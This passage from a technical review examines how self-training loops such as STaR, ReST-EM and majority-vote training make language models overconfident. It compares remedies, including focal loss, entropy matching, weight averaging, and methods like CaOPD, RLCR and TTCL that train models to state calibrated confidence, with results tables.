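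Restarting from the original model each round, as STaR also does, stops the effects of repeated fine-tuning from accumulating in the weights. Singh and colleagues found that restarting did about as well on APPS as continuing from the last model, and much better on a programming test outside the training data. But each round still depends on the previous one, because the solutions come from the latest model. In the two-answer example, where training fits the data exactly, restarting would make no difference.

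The limit of ten solutions probably matters more for calibration. As in the shell problems, it stops questions with the favoured answer from dominating the data, so confidence in the two-answer example would stay near 60%. The limit doesn't work for problems the model rarely solves.

On MATH, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so repetition helped. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily on both benchmarks, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

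ReST-EM didn't obviously narrow the model's output. The largest model's pass@k improved at every k tested, and the accuracy of its majority answer across 64 samples on MATH rose from 44.0% to 48.8%. As with PaLM-540B, the model must have learned something beyond giving its most common answers more often. Singh and colleagues didn't measure calibration. The growing gap between training and test accuracy is concerning, because a model that becomes as confident on new problems as on those it was trained on will be overconfident on the new ones.

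Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked variety more closely over nine rounds in *B-STaR*. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on MATH. In each round, they drew 32 solutions per problem and continued training the model from the previous round. The proportion of distinct equations among its correct solutions fell sharply, and the accuracy gains shrank. The table compares this loop with alternatives. The last column shows the percentage of problems for which 32 samples included at least four different correct solutions.

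| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) | Four different solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Continuing from the last model, correctness filter | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| The same, with a reward model that scores each step | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

With only the correctness filter, the model trained in the continuing loop solved more problems on the first attempt than the model trained on the dataset's solutions, but fewer within 32 attempts. As with Gemma-2-2B, whether this makes the model overconfident depends on how much its wrong answers agree with each other. Zeng and colleagues didn't report that agreement or measure calibration.

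B-STaR adjusts the sampling temperature and the reward threshold every round to get many different correct solutions. The selected temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.0 in the fourth and 1.1 in most later ones. This is consistent with the model's output distribution sharpening during training, since a sharper model would need a higher temperature to produce the same variety, although the low temperature early on also helped a weak model find correct solutions.

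Direct measurements of calibration over several rounds of correctness filtering are less clear. Yeom and colleagues found that three rounds of STaR had mixed effects, and calibration error increased greatly in only one of six models.

### Repeated votes and the same answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for much longer. Their method is nearly the same as TTRL and uses 32 responses in each vote. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, and tested it on other competitions.

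Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with the true answers, and it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly double the original model's. Then the reward suddenly jumped, the model moved far from its starting distribution, and test accuracy collapsed. The responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

Shafayat and colleagues describe the tokens before the answer as having very high entropy, so average token entropy would have been misleading here too. Measured by answer share, the model was almost completely certain of its answers, even though nearly all of them were wrong.

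*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a stranger version of this failure. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated the mass of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula. All its responses agreed, so they earned the full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, but its answer share no longer reflected that ability.

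*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority rewards make a model certain of its answer to each question, but the proof doesn't explain why the model gives the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, when a model keeps getting new problems, always giving the same answer is an easier way to reach agreement than solving each one.

When the model was trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy stayed high for that test. It soon gave the same answer in every sample for nearly every problem, and after that the reward no longer changed it. Its overconfidence gap, measured by answer share, must therefore have been nearly as large as its error rate.

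Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse on DAPO:

- Fixed labels. The original model voted on every problem once, and training used those labels throughout. Accuracy was comparable and training was much more stable, because giving the same answer to every question no longer earned the full reward.
- Easier problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse through three passes over the data. Choosing them by the size of the majority worked as well as choosing them by true accuracy.
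- Early stopping. Labelled answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find the peak in accuracy.

None of these changes is designed to keep the model calibrated. In the two-answer example, fine-tuning repeatedly on the first round's votes would hold confidence at 0.648 instead of letting it rise to 0.899. Reinforcement learning on the same fixed labels would still push confidence towards 1, because always giving A earns the most reward. Early stopping wouldn't help either, because accuracy in the example rises as long as the gap grows.

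The collapse has occurred in more than one experiment. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply when three Qwen models trained on MATH with majority votes. The conditions under which such training works are still unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

### Repeated revision without retraining

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration over repeated rounds of what they call self-improvement and found that models became increasingly overconfident. But most of their experiments involved no training. The model answered a multiple-choice question, then repeatedly wrote feedback on its answer and used it to revise the answer.

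One study tested Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It reported that expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose over the rounds and that high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first. For Llama-2 with the simplest prompt, accuracy also fell over the rounds. A fall in accuracy can raise ECE even if confidence stays the same, so the increase doesn't show how much more confident the model became.

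One version of the experiment fine-tuned the models on a dataset of self-corrections from another group's earlier paper, not on each round's new answers. Llama-2 had higher accuracy and lower ECE with this training than with the simplest prompt alone, while the DeepSeek-trained model did worse on both. These results are evidence about repeated self-revision, but they don't show what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs.

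Huang, Li and colleagues also tried correcting the models' confidence with a learned form of temperature scaling, applied once before the rounds of revision, once after them, or in every round. In the abstract they report that calibrating in every round reduced ECE most, but in the conclusion they favour calibrating afterwards. The detailed results support calibrating afterwards, which gave a markedly lower ECE than either alternative. For Llama-2, both alternatives were worse than no calibration.

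Each revision may shift the model's confidence, so that an earlier calibration correction no longer fits. Retraining a model could have the same effect, although the loss of calibration may be small. After five rounds of the trivia experiment, the original temperature gave an expected calibration error of 0.090, compared with 0.089 for a temperature refitted on labelled answers.

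## Changing the training loop to keep uncertainty

Repeated passes and truncated sampling sharpened the model in the trivia experiment, so the simplest remedy is to train on each answer once and sample without truncation. These changes don't help when the sharpening has another cause. If it comes from a correctness filter, engineers need to balance the number of solutions per question, and if it comes from a majority vote, they need to add outside information. They can also change the loss, average the weights of two versions of the model, or rescale its confidence after training.

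### Six remedies in the trivia experiment

Sumit and colleagues tested six remedies with three random seeds each. Three of them change the loss to discourage very confident predictions:

- Truncated cross-entropy ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues (2026) proposed it to delay model collapse. Training can still raise a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, but then stops.
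- An entropy bonus subtracts λ times the entropy of the model's prediction from the loss. With two possible answers, λ = 0.5 and a target that never changes, the loss is lowest when the model gives the target a probability of 0.90 instead of 1.
- The focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability. With γ = 2, a token at 0.5 has 25 times the weight of a token at 0.9.

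The other three change the data or how often the model trains on it. One trains for one pass over the data instead of two. Another draws two exact samples per question, which requires twice as much generation. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two samples differ 32% of the time, so the training data reflects some of the model's uncertainty. The last replaces half of the generated answers with reference answers, which someone has to supply.

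The table shows the results after five rounds. Drift is confidence minus accuracy, measured from a calibrated start.

| Training | Drift (points) | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.711 | 86.7 |
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0 |
| Single pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1 |
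| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8 |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1 |

No remedy did well on both drift and AUROC. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept confidence within two points of accuracy, but their improvements in AUROC over the standard loop could be due to chance. The focal loss and the two-sample method improved AUROC but left the model underconfident. Using reference answers made it the most underconfident and did not clearly improve AUROC. Accuracy ended between 56.3% and 56.9% in every version.

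The focal loss causes underconfidence because it isn't a strictly proper score, which means that a model can minimise it perfectly and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.80 and trains on exact samples of its own answers. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at 0.80, so on average training doesn't change this probability. The expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.63, because it gives little weight to answers to which the model already gives a high probability.

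The remedies that kept drift small may have done so partly because of their settings. The entropy bonus limits confidence at a level that depends on λ, not on how often the model is right. In single runs, truncated cross-entropy drifted by +0.6 points when its threshold was raised to 0.95, and focal loss drifted by −20.0 points with γ = 3. Another model could easily need different settings. With the entropy bonus, multiple-choice confidence didn't drift, but the entropy of the generated answers still fell by about 46% over four rounds.

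It is less clear why some remedies improved the ranking. Sumit and colleagues point out that AUROC was higher when the model fitted its single answers less closely, at 0.704 for the standard loop, 0.721 for two passes over half of the answers, 0.727 for a single pass and 0.742 for the focal loss. One possible reason is that fitting one random answer hides which questions the model was unsure about. A model that starts at 60/40 and closely fits one sample can end up nearly certain, just like one that starts at 95/5. Training on two samples that disagree preserves some of that difference.

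Three seeds aren't enough to show that the focal loss does more than reduce the amount of training. Its AUROC was 0.021 higher than that of training for two passes over half of the answers, but the difference could be chance. The researchers also ran more seeds of the focal loss because its first run had a high AUROC, which may make its average slightly too high.

The experiment probably understates the drawbacks of some remedies. Except in the version with reference answers, the loop had no information about which answers were right, so cutting the second pass lost nothing useful. With a correctness filter, a second pass might teach the model something, but Sumit and colleagues didn't test the remedies in that setting.

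### Keeping a teacher's uncertainty

When a language model learns from a teacher's token probabilities, the choice of loss can cause sharpening. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* compares training on the student's own text (on-policy distillation) with training on other text, using both the forward and the reverse divergence. The low entropy of on-policy distillation came mainly from the reverse divergence. Using the student's own text raised entropy, but the effect was two to three times smaller. The results each came from a single seed, but they suggest that replacing the reverse divergence while still training on the student's text would preserve more uncertainty.

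Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, change it only where the teacher is uncertain. Used everywhere, the forward divergence can make a small student spread probability over unlikely tokens. Their loss therefore adds it only at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, which is about 15–20% of tokens:

loss = reverse divergence + 1[teacher entropy > 0.8] · forward divergence

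In one experiment, three small Qwen3 models were trained with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. With the reverse divergence alone, only 6.8% of the 1.7-billion-parameter student's tokens on AIME problems had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. The combined loss brought the student's share much closer to the teacher's. Average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for the three students, from smallest to largest. More than half of the largest gain came from solving six more problems in two small contest sets.

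An entropy bonus produced about the same average entropy as the combined loss, but the student's predictions matched the teacher's less well at uncertain positions. A student can match the teacher's entropy while giving probability to the wrong tokens. For example, a teacher that is equally likely to start with algebra or with trial and error has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a student that is equally likely to start with algebra or with a useless remark. Jin and colleagues judged the models by accuracy, pass rates and entropy, so we don't know whether closer agreement with the teacher improved calibration.

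Jha and Kumar did measure calibration. Their method, CADENCE, includes a penalty for having a different entropy from the teacher's, applied only to tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 1 nat:

penalty = 0.1 · average of (student entropy − teacher entropy)²

Removing this penalty raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.078 to 0.113 but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so most of the increase in ECE probably came from changes in confidence. Removing any other part of CADENCE affected calibration less, and ECE never exceeded 0.093.

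This result is encouraging but weak evidence for using the penalty in self-training. It comes from one paper, in which a 0.5-billion-parameter student learned from a larger, separate teacher and an answer key. The parts of CADENCE also affect one another, so the penalty may have less effect without the others. The penalty also depends on a well-calibrated teacher, and the one in the paper had an ECE of 0.061. A teacher that has seen the solution has low entropy because it has information the student lacks, so matching its entropy could make the student overconfident.

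### Averaging early and late weights

Long training on the same examples can make a model repeat one solution. Dang and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the weights of two versions of the model:

new weights = ½ · weights after the first pass + ½ · latest weights

Averaging the trained model's weights with an early copy adapts an idea from Wortsman and colleagues (2022), who averaged a fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. It requires saving the early copy, but the averaged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

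With Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, averaging each later version with the early one prevented the fall in pass@k, and both pass@k and pass@1 rose throughout training. On MATH-500, choosing among several samples by majority vote or with a reward model worked 5–7% better with the averaged model than with the final one. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from an early or late version.

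Dang and colleagues explain the trade-off with an upper bound. If ρ is the success rate on each problem, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

In the earlier two-problem example, training changed the success rates from 50% and 50% to 100% and 10%. The average error rate fell from 0.50 to 0.45, but its variance across the two problems rose from 0 to 0.20, so the bound on pass@4 fell from 94% to 84%. A high sampling temperature lowers the variance but raises the average error. In the paper's experiments, averaging the weights lowered both.

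They didn't measure calibration. Averaging could reduce overconfidence if the model had been repeating the same wrong answer, but it probably wouldn't help when both versions strongly favour that answer. They could test this on the solutions they had already sampled by comparing how often each answer appeared with how often it was correct. The method still needs to be tested on a model trained on its own outputs.

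### Recalibrating without labels

Rescaling a model's confidence after training can correct a shift in temperature whatever its cause. Sumit and colleagues tested a way to choose the temperature for each round without new labels:

1. Use labelled questions to fit a temperature for the starting model. This happens only once.
2. Compute the starting model's average entropy at that temperature on a set of questions, which don't need labels.
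3. After a round of training, run the new model on the same questions.
4. Adjust the new model's temperature until its average entropy matches the starting model's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after each later round, since further training can make the old temperature wrong.

Model B in the earlier example became more confident but no more accurate, so matching the starting model's entropy returns its confidence to the correct 60%.

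The table compares ECE after five rounds with three choices of temperature.

| Model and training | Starting model's temperature | Entropy matching | Temperature refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard loop | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, two exact samples per question | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
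| 8B, reference answers only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching was nearly as good as using labels in every case except label smoothing, where ECE was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 with labels. Sumit and colleagues suggest that smoothing changes the shape of the distribution as well as its temperature. For example, if the starting model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and smoothing changes them to 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, confidence in the top option stays the same but entropy rises. Matching the original entropy then raises the top probability to 0.74, which introduces an error.

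Matching the top probability instead would avoid this problem. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) does so for image classifiers that adapt their prompt to each test image. It chooses the temperature that brings the adapted model's top probability closest to the original model's.

Sumit and colleagues got good ranking and reasonable calibration by combining the focal loss with entropy matching. After rescaling, AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. ECE was 0.094, slightly worse than the standard loop's 0.090, so the combination improved ranking but not calibration.

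Rescaling alone doesn't reliably help a model choose which questions to leave unanswered. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained with reinforcement learning answered medical questions and stated confidences between 0.5 and 1. The best-fitting temperature was about 48, which compressed these values to between 0.50 and 0.62. Their order stayed the same, so the model was no better at choosing which questions to skip.

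### When training has raised accuracy

Entropy matching assumes that the trained model should be as uncertain as the starting model. That assumption was reasonable in the trivia experiment, where accuracy hardly changed, but it is wrong for Model A, which became 90% confident because it was right 90% of the time. Model A has the same entropy as Model B, so entropy matching would also lower its confidence to 60% and leave it underconfident by 30 points.

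Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, studied a related problem. Instruction-tuned models are often more overconfident than their pretrained versions, so one could choose the temperature that brings their predictions closest to the pretrained model's. But if the pretrained model is calibrated and the tuned model copies its confidence exactly, any gain in accuracy becomes underconfidence:

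underconfidence = share of questions where the models disagree · accuracy gain on those questions

If the tuned and pretrained models disagree on 30% of questions, and on those questions the tuned model is right 50% of the time and the pretrained model 20%, the tuned model is underconfident by 9 percentage points.

Disagreement also distorts the fit. With two options, if the pretrained model gives the tuned model's answer less than 50%, the closest match is an infinite temperature, which lowers the tuned model's confidence only to 50%. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU, ECE fell from 23.68% to 8.60%. Temperature scaling with labels reached only 9.75%, perhaps because the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each subject and had few labels for some of them.

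*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that discarding every question on which the pretrained and tuned models disagree wastes useful information. The median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. Calibration improved as the researchers put these questions back, up to about half, and then got worse. Since disagreements tend to raise the fitted temperature, this suggests that using only agreements often leaves the tuned model somewhat overconfident.

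Their method includes every question on which the pretrained and tuned models disagree, but gives each one a weight. The weight is the pretrained model's probability for the tuned model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer, multiplied by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models. If the pretrained model gives its top answer 0.4 and the tuned model's answer 0.3, the ratio is 0.75. If the average for the other models is 0.6, the weight is 0.45. Compared with using only questions on which the two models agree, this lowered average ECE from 6.65% to 5.07% on MedMCQA and from 7.79% to 5.70% on MathQA.

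Neither method would calibrate Model A. Suppose the starting model answers 60 of every 100 questions correctly, and Model A keeps those 60 answers and corrects 30 of the 40 mistakes. The two models agree on 70 questions and are right on 60 of them, or 86%. But the starting model's confidence on those 70 questions is 60%, so fitting to the agreements would again lower Model A's confidence to 60%. The models' agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but the starting model's confidence doesn't reflect it. Adding the disagreements wouldn't help, because the starting model gives Model A's answers a probability of only 40% on those questions.

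Distinguishing Model A from Model B requires labelled answers, but 100 are enough. With that many, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3 points for Model A and 5 for Model B, much smaller than the 30-point difference between them. A loop with a correctness filter already has an answer key, so engineers can keep some of its questions out of training and use them to fit the temperature.

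## Teaching the model to state its own success rate

A model can keep its sharp answers if it also states, as a separate number, how likely they are to be correct. Several recent methods train models to do this. In the simplest version, the model answers each training question k times and is then trained to state the fraction of correct attempts as its confidence.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia eight times and answers correctly five times. The target for its stated success rate is 5/8, or 0.625. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 8) ≈ 0.17, so the model's true success rate could easily be 0.5 or 0.75. With 32 attempts and the same proportion correct, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

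These errors matter less than their size suggests, because the estimate is correct on average. When training minimises squared error, a model that can't tell a group of questions apart learns their average target, and the errors mostly cancel. In principle, even one attempt per question would be enough. But when the target is text for the model to imitate, too few attempts can cause overconfidence. With one attempt per question, a model that succeeds 70% of the time gets the target "1.0" for 70% of the questions and "0.0" for the rest. If it learns to write the most common target, it always states 1.0. With eight attempts, the most common target is 0.75.

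### Calibration-aware on-policy distillation

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues attribute overconfidence after self-distillation to a teacher that has seen the answer. Their remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes what that teacher predicts about confidence. It works with both SDFT and SDPO:

1. The student attempts a question several times without privileged context, and a checker marks the attempts. The fraction correct is the target, say 0.625.
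2. The student writes another attempt, which ends with a stated confidence. The training program replaces that number with 0.625.
3. The teacher's prompt contains a solution with its own stated confidence, often 1.0. The program replaces this number with 0.625 too.
4. The student and teacher each predict every token of the edited attempt, and the optimiser reduces the reverse divergence between their predictions.

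The program keeps drawing new attempts from the latest model, so the target rises as the student improves.

The edit to the teacher's prompt probably matters most. The loss compares the student's predictions with the teacher's, so the number in the student's attempt isn't itself a label. If the teacher's prompt still contained 1.0, the teacher would probably still assign high probability to 1.0. The method therefore depends on the teacher copying the edited number. The training signal for the tokens before the confidence statement barely changes, so accuracy shouldn't suffer.

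The table shows results without and with CaOPD.

| Model and task | Method | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 12.9 → −3.3 | 0.157 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 31.1 → −5.7 | 0.298 → 0.133 |
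| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 31.9 → 22.7 | 0.286 → 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.304 → 0.177 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 30.5 → 11.0 | 0.314 → 0.180 |

ECE fell in all eight cases, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Two of the ECE figures without CaOPD (0.298 and 0.286) are smaller than the corresponding gaps, which is impossible if both were computed from the same answers, so small differences in the table mean little.

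The gap alone makes CaOPD look better than it is. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT on tool use, the gap almost disappeared because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others, but the ECE was still 0.228. With SDPO on chemistry, the gap went from 12.9 to −3.3 points, while ECE hardly changed. The Brier score did improve there, falling from 0.177 to 0.134. Always stating 80%, which is about the model's accuracy, would have scored 0.16, which is better than SDPO without CaOPD but worse than SDPO with it.

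Olmo-3-7B remained overconfident by 22.7 points with SDPO on chemistry. One possible reason is that the targets measure success on training questions, which the model may solve more often than new ones. Another is that a model with a sharp output distribution gives the same answer on repeated attempts. If all eight attempts at a question give the same answer, the target is 0 or 1, as it would be with a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that CaOPD needed about eight attempts per question to remove most of the overconfidence.

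### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't need to estimate a success rate for each question. The model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is correct with probability 0.625. Stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.25, while stating 62.5% gives 0.39, the highest possible. In general, a model that states its true probability p of being correct earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict.

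Zhang and colleagues compared RLCR with GRPO, which rewards only correct answers, and with CaOPD. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE.

| Model and task | GRPO | RLCR | CaOPD with SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 74.5%, 0.169 | 65.8%, 0.143 | 80.3%, 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7%, 0.304 | 61.9%, 0.175 | 70.9%, 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 59.7%, 0.353 | 53.4%, 0.229 | 64.0%, 0.241 |
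| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4%, 0.286 | 60.6%, 0.214 | 67.6%, 0.180 |

RLCR was better calibrated than GRPO in every case but between 4 and 9 points less accurate. The reward formula doesn't require this loss. It probably happens because a single reward applies to the whole response, so sound reasoning can get a low score if the confidence stated at the end is badly chosen. CaOPD was more accurate than RLCR in every case and had lower ECE in three of the four. Part of its accuracy lead comes from SDPO, which beat GRPO on chemistry even without CaOPD. The comparison also comes from CaOPD's developers, who may have tuned their own method more carefully.

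Some of the same researchers have tried improving calibration without a confidence target. In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts whether each attempt will succeed, and attempts that contradict the prediction get twice the usual weight in training. Late in training on science questions, 23.9% of predicted successes failed when this method was added to SDPO, compared with 34.2% for SDPO alone. Giving extra weight to all failures, whatever the model had predicted, lowered the figure almost as much, to 25.0%, so most of the benefit there may have come from the emphasis on failures. On tool use, the full method did better than weighting failures alone (33.6% compared with 39.3%).

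### Distilling agreement among samples

CaOPD and RLCR both need a way to check answers. Without one, agreement among the model's own samples can stand in for the success rate. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, use a weighted version of the answer share. The model answers a question several times, then judges each response, and the probability it gives to "Yes, this is correct" becomes that response's weight. The target for an answer is

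total weight of the responses with that answer / total weight of all responses

If five responses give the answer Canberra with a weight of 0.9 each and three give Sydney with a weight of 0.6 each, the target for Canberra is 4.5/6.3, or 0.71, instead of the unweighted 0.625. Training moves the model's "Yes" probability for each response towards the target for its answer. The method also fine-tunes the model on responses with high targets, which probably sharpens its answers as majority-vote training does.

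Huang and colleagues trained three models on questions from nine datasets, without using the correct answers, and tested them on six benchmarks. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and AUROC rose in 13. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, ECE fell from 13.7% to 3.8% and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.4%. On MathQA, which wasn't in the training data, ECE fell from 12.6% to 8.6%.

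Some of the largest improvements came from correcting underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 89.4% of the time on GSM8K but had an ECE of 87.4%, so it must have given "Yes" a very low probability even for correct answers. Training reduced its ECE to 16.9%, largely by raising that probability. The method failed in one case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K, where ECE was still 40.0% after training and AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

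### Rewarding a match with answer shares

Test-time calibration learning (TTCL), by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, a separate team from the one behind CaOPD, uses answer shares in reinforcement learning. It trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, each with an answer and a stated confidence, and earns two rewards:

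answer reward = 1 if the answer matches the majority, otherwise 0

confidence reward = −(stated confidence − answer's share)²

The answer reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens. This keeps a badly chosen confidence from penalising good reasoning. If the model answers Canberra in 62.5% of responses and Sydney in 37.5%, the best confidence to state is 0.625 after Canberra and 0.375 after Sydney. CaOPD would give 0.625 as the target after both, because it sets one target for the whole question.

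The answer reward makes the majority answer more common, which would also raise the confidence target if TTCL used the current model's shares. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model could end up giving the same wrong answer every time with nearly 100% confidence. They therefore store the original model's shares and move them only 1% of the way toward the current shares after each pass over the questions. After 40 passes, two-thirds of the target still comes from the original shares.

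The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. In the "majority label" version, the confidence reward replaces the share with 1 if the answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before → after TTCL (%) | ECE before | ECE with majority label | ECE with TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
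| AMC | 62.8 → 80.6 | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 → 30.8 | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Natural Questions | 9.6 → 14.8 | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.190 |
| HotpotQA | 12.8 → 15.3 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.330 |

Soft targets make a large difference here, because the share preserves the margin of the vote, which a majority label discards.

Training can lower a model's ECE while turning overconfidence into serious underconfidence. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.451 to 0.335, but the trained model stated an average confidence of 17% and was right 50% of the time. This may be because it phrased the same answer in different ways, which would split that answer's share among several versions.

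Zhang and colleagues also prove that TTCL's average confidence loss is within 2ε of the ideal loss, which uses an answer's probability of being correct as the target. Here ε is the average distance between that probability and the answer's share. If the shares are off by 0.3 on average, the bound allows the losses to differ by as much as 0.6, which is large because neither loss can exceed 1. The theorem is therefore of little use unless the answer shares are already close to calibrated.

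### Distilling the model's judgement of its answer

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use P(True) instead of votes. Their method, SECL, relies on the finding that a model is often better calibrated when it judges an answer than when it states a percentage. Models also tend to approve whatever answer they see, so SECL compares P(True) for the model's answer with P(True) for several alternatives:

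target = e^(P(True) of the answer / τ) / sum of the same expression over the answer and its alternatives

The temperature τ is fixed for each model. SECL adapts the model as it works through a stream of questions. When the entropy of the model's output suggests that the type of question has changed, SECL trains it on the next 50 questions, skipping those where its stated confidence is already close to the target. The original model supplies all the targets, so errors from training can't feed back into them. Each update trains the model toward a confidence at most 7.5 points from the one it stated. If the model states 90% and the target is 30%, for example, the update trains it toward 82.5%.

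Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE before → after | Reduction | Brier score after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 71% | 0.241 | 0.510 → 0.587 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 63% | 0.222 | 0.684 → 0.643 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 78% | 0.254 | 0.558 → 0.548 |
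| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 56% | 0.251 | 0.600 → 0.521 |

The 56–78% reductions in ECE are less impressive alongside the other two measures. AUROC fell in three of the four models, and after training, Gemma and Phi had slightly worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50%. SECL removed much of the overconfidence, but the models' stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The reductions in ECE also depended on the order of the questions, ranging from 16% to 60% when the four subjects came in reverse order.

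The target may partly explain the weak ranking. P(True) can't exceed 1, so with three alternatives and the temperature used for Llama-3.2-3B (0.7), the formula can't produce a target above 0.58. Training on this target discourages high confidence even for answers with P(True) close to 1.

The method also needs a model that judges answers better than it states confidence. Qwen2.5-3B didn't meet this condition, and SECL brought no improvement.

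### When answer shares are a bad target

The table gives the targets for the Australian capital question when five of eight responses say Canberra and when five of eight say Sydney. The Self-Calibration targets are calculated assuming that all responses have equal weight.

| Method | Canberra leads 5–3: target after "Canberra" / "Sydney" | Sydney leads 5–3: target after "Canberra" / "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
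| CaOPD | 0.625 / 0.625 | 0.375 / 0.375 |
| RLCR | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Self-Calibration and TTCL | 0.625 / 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.625 |

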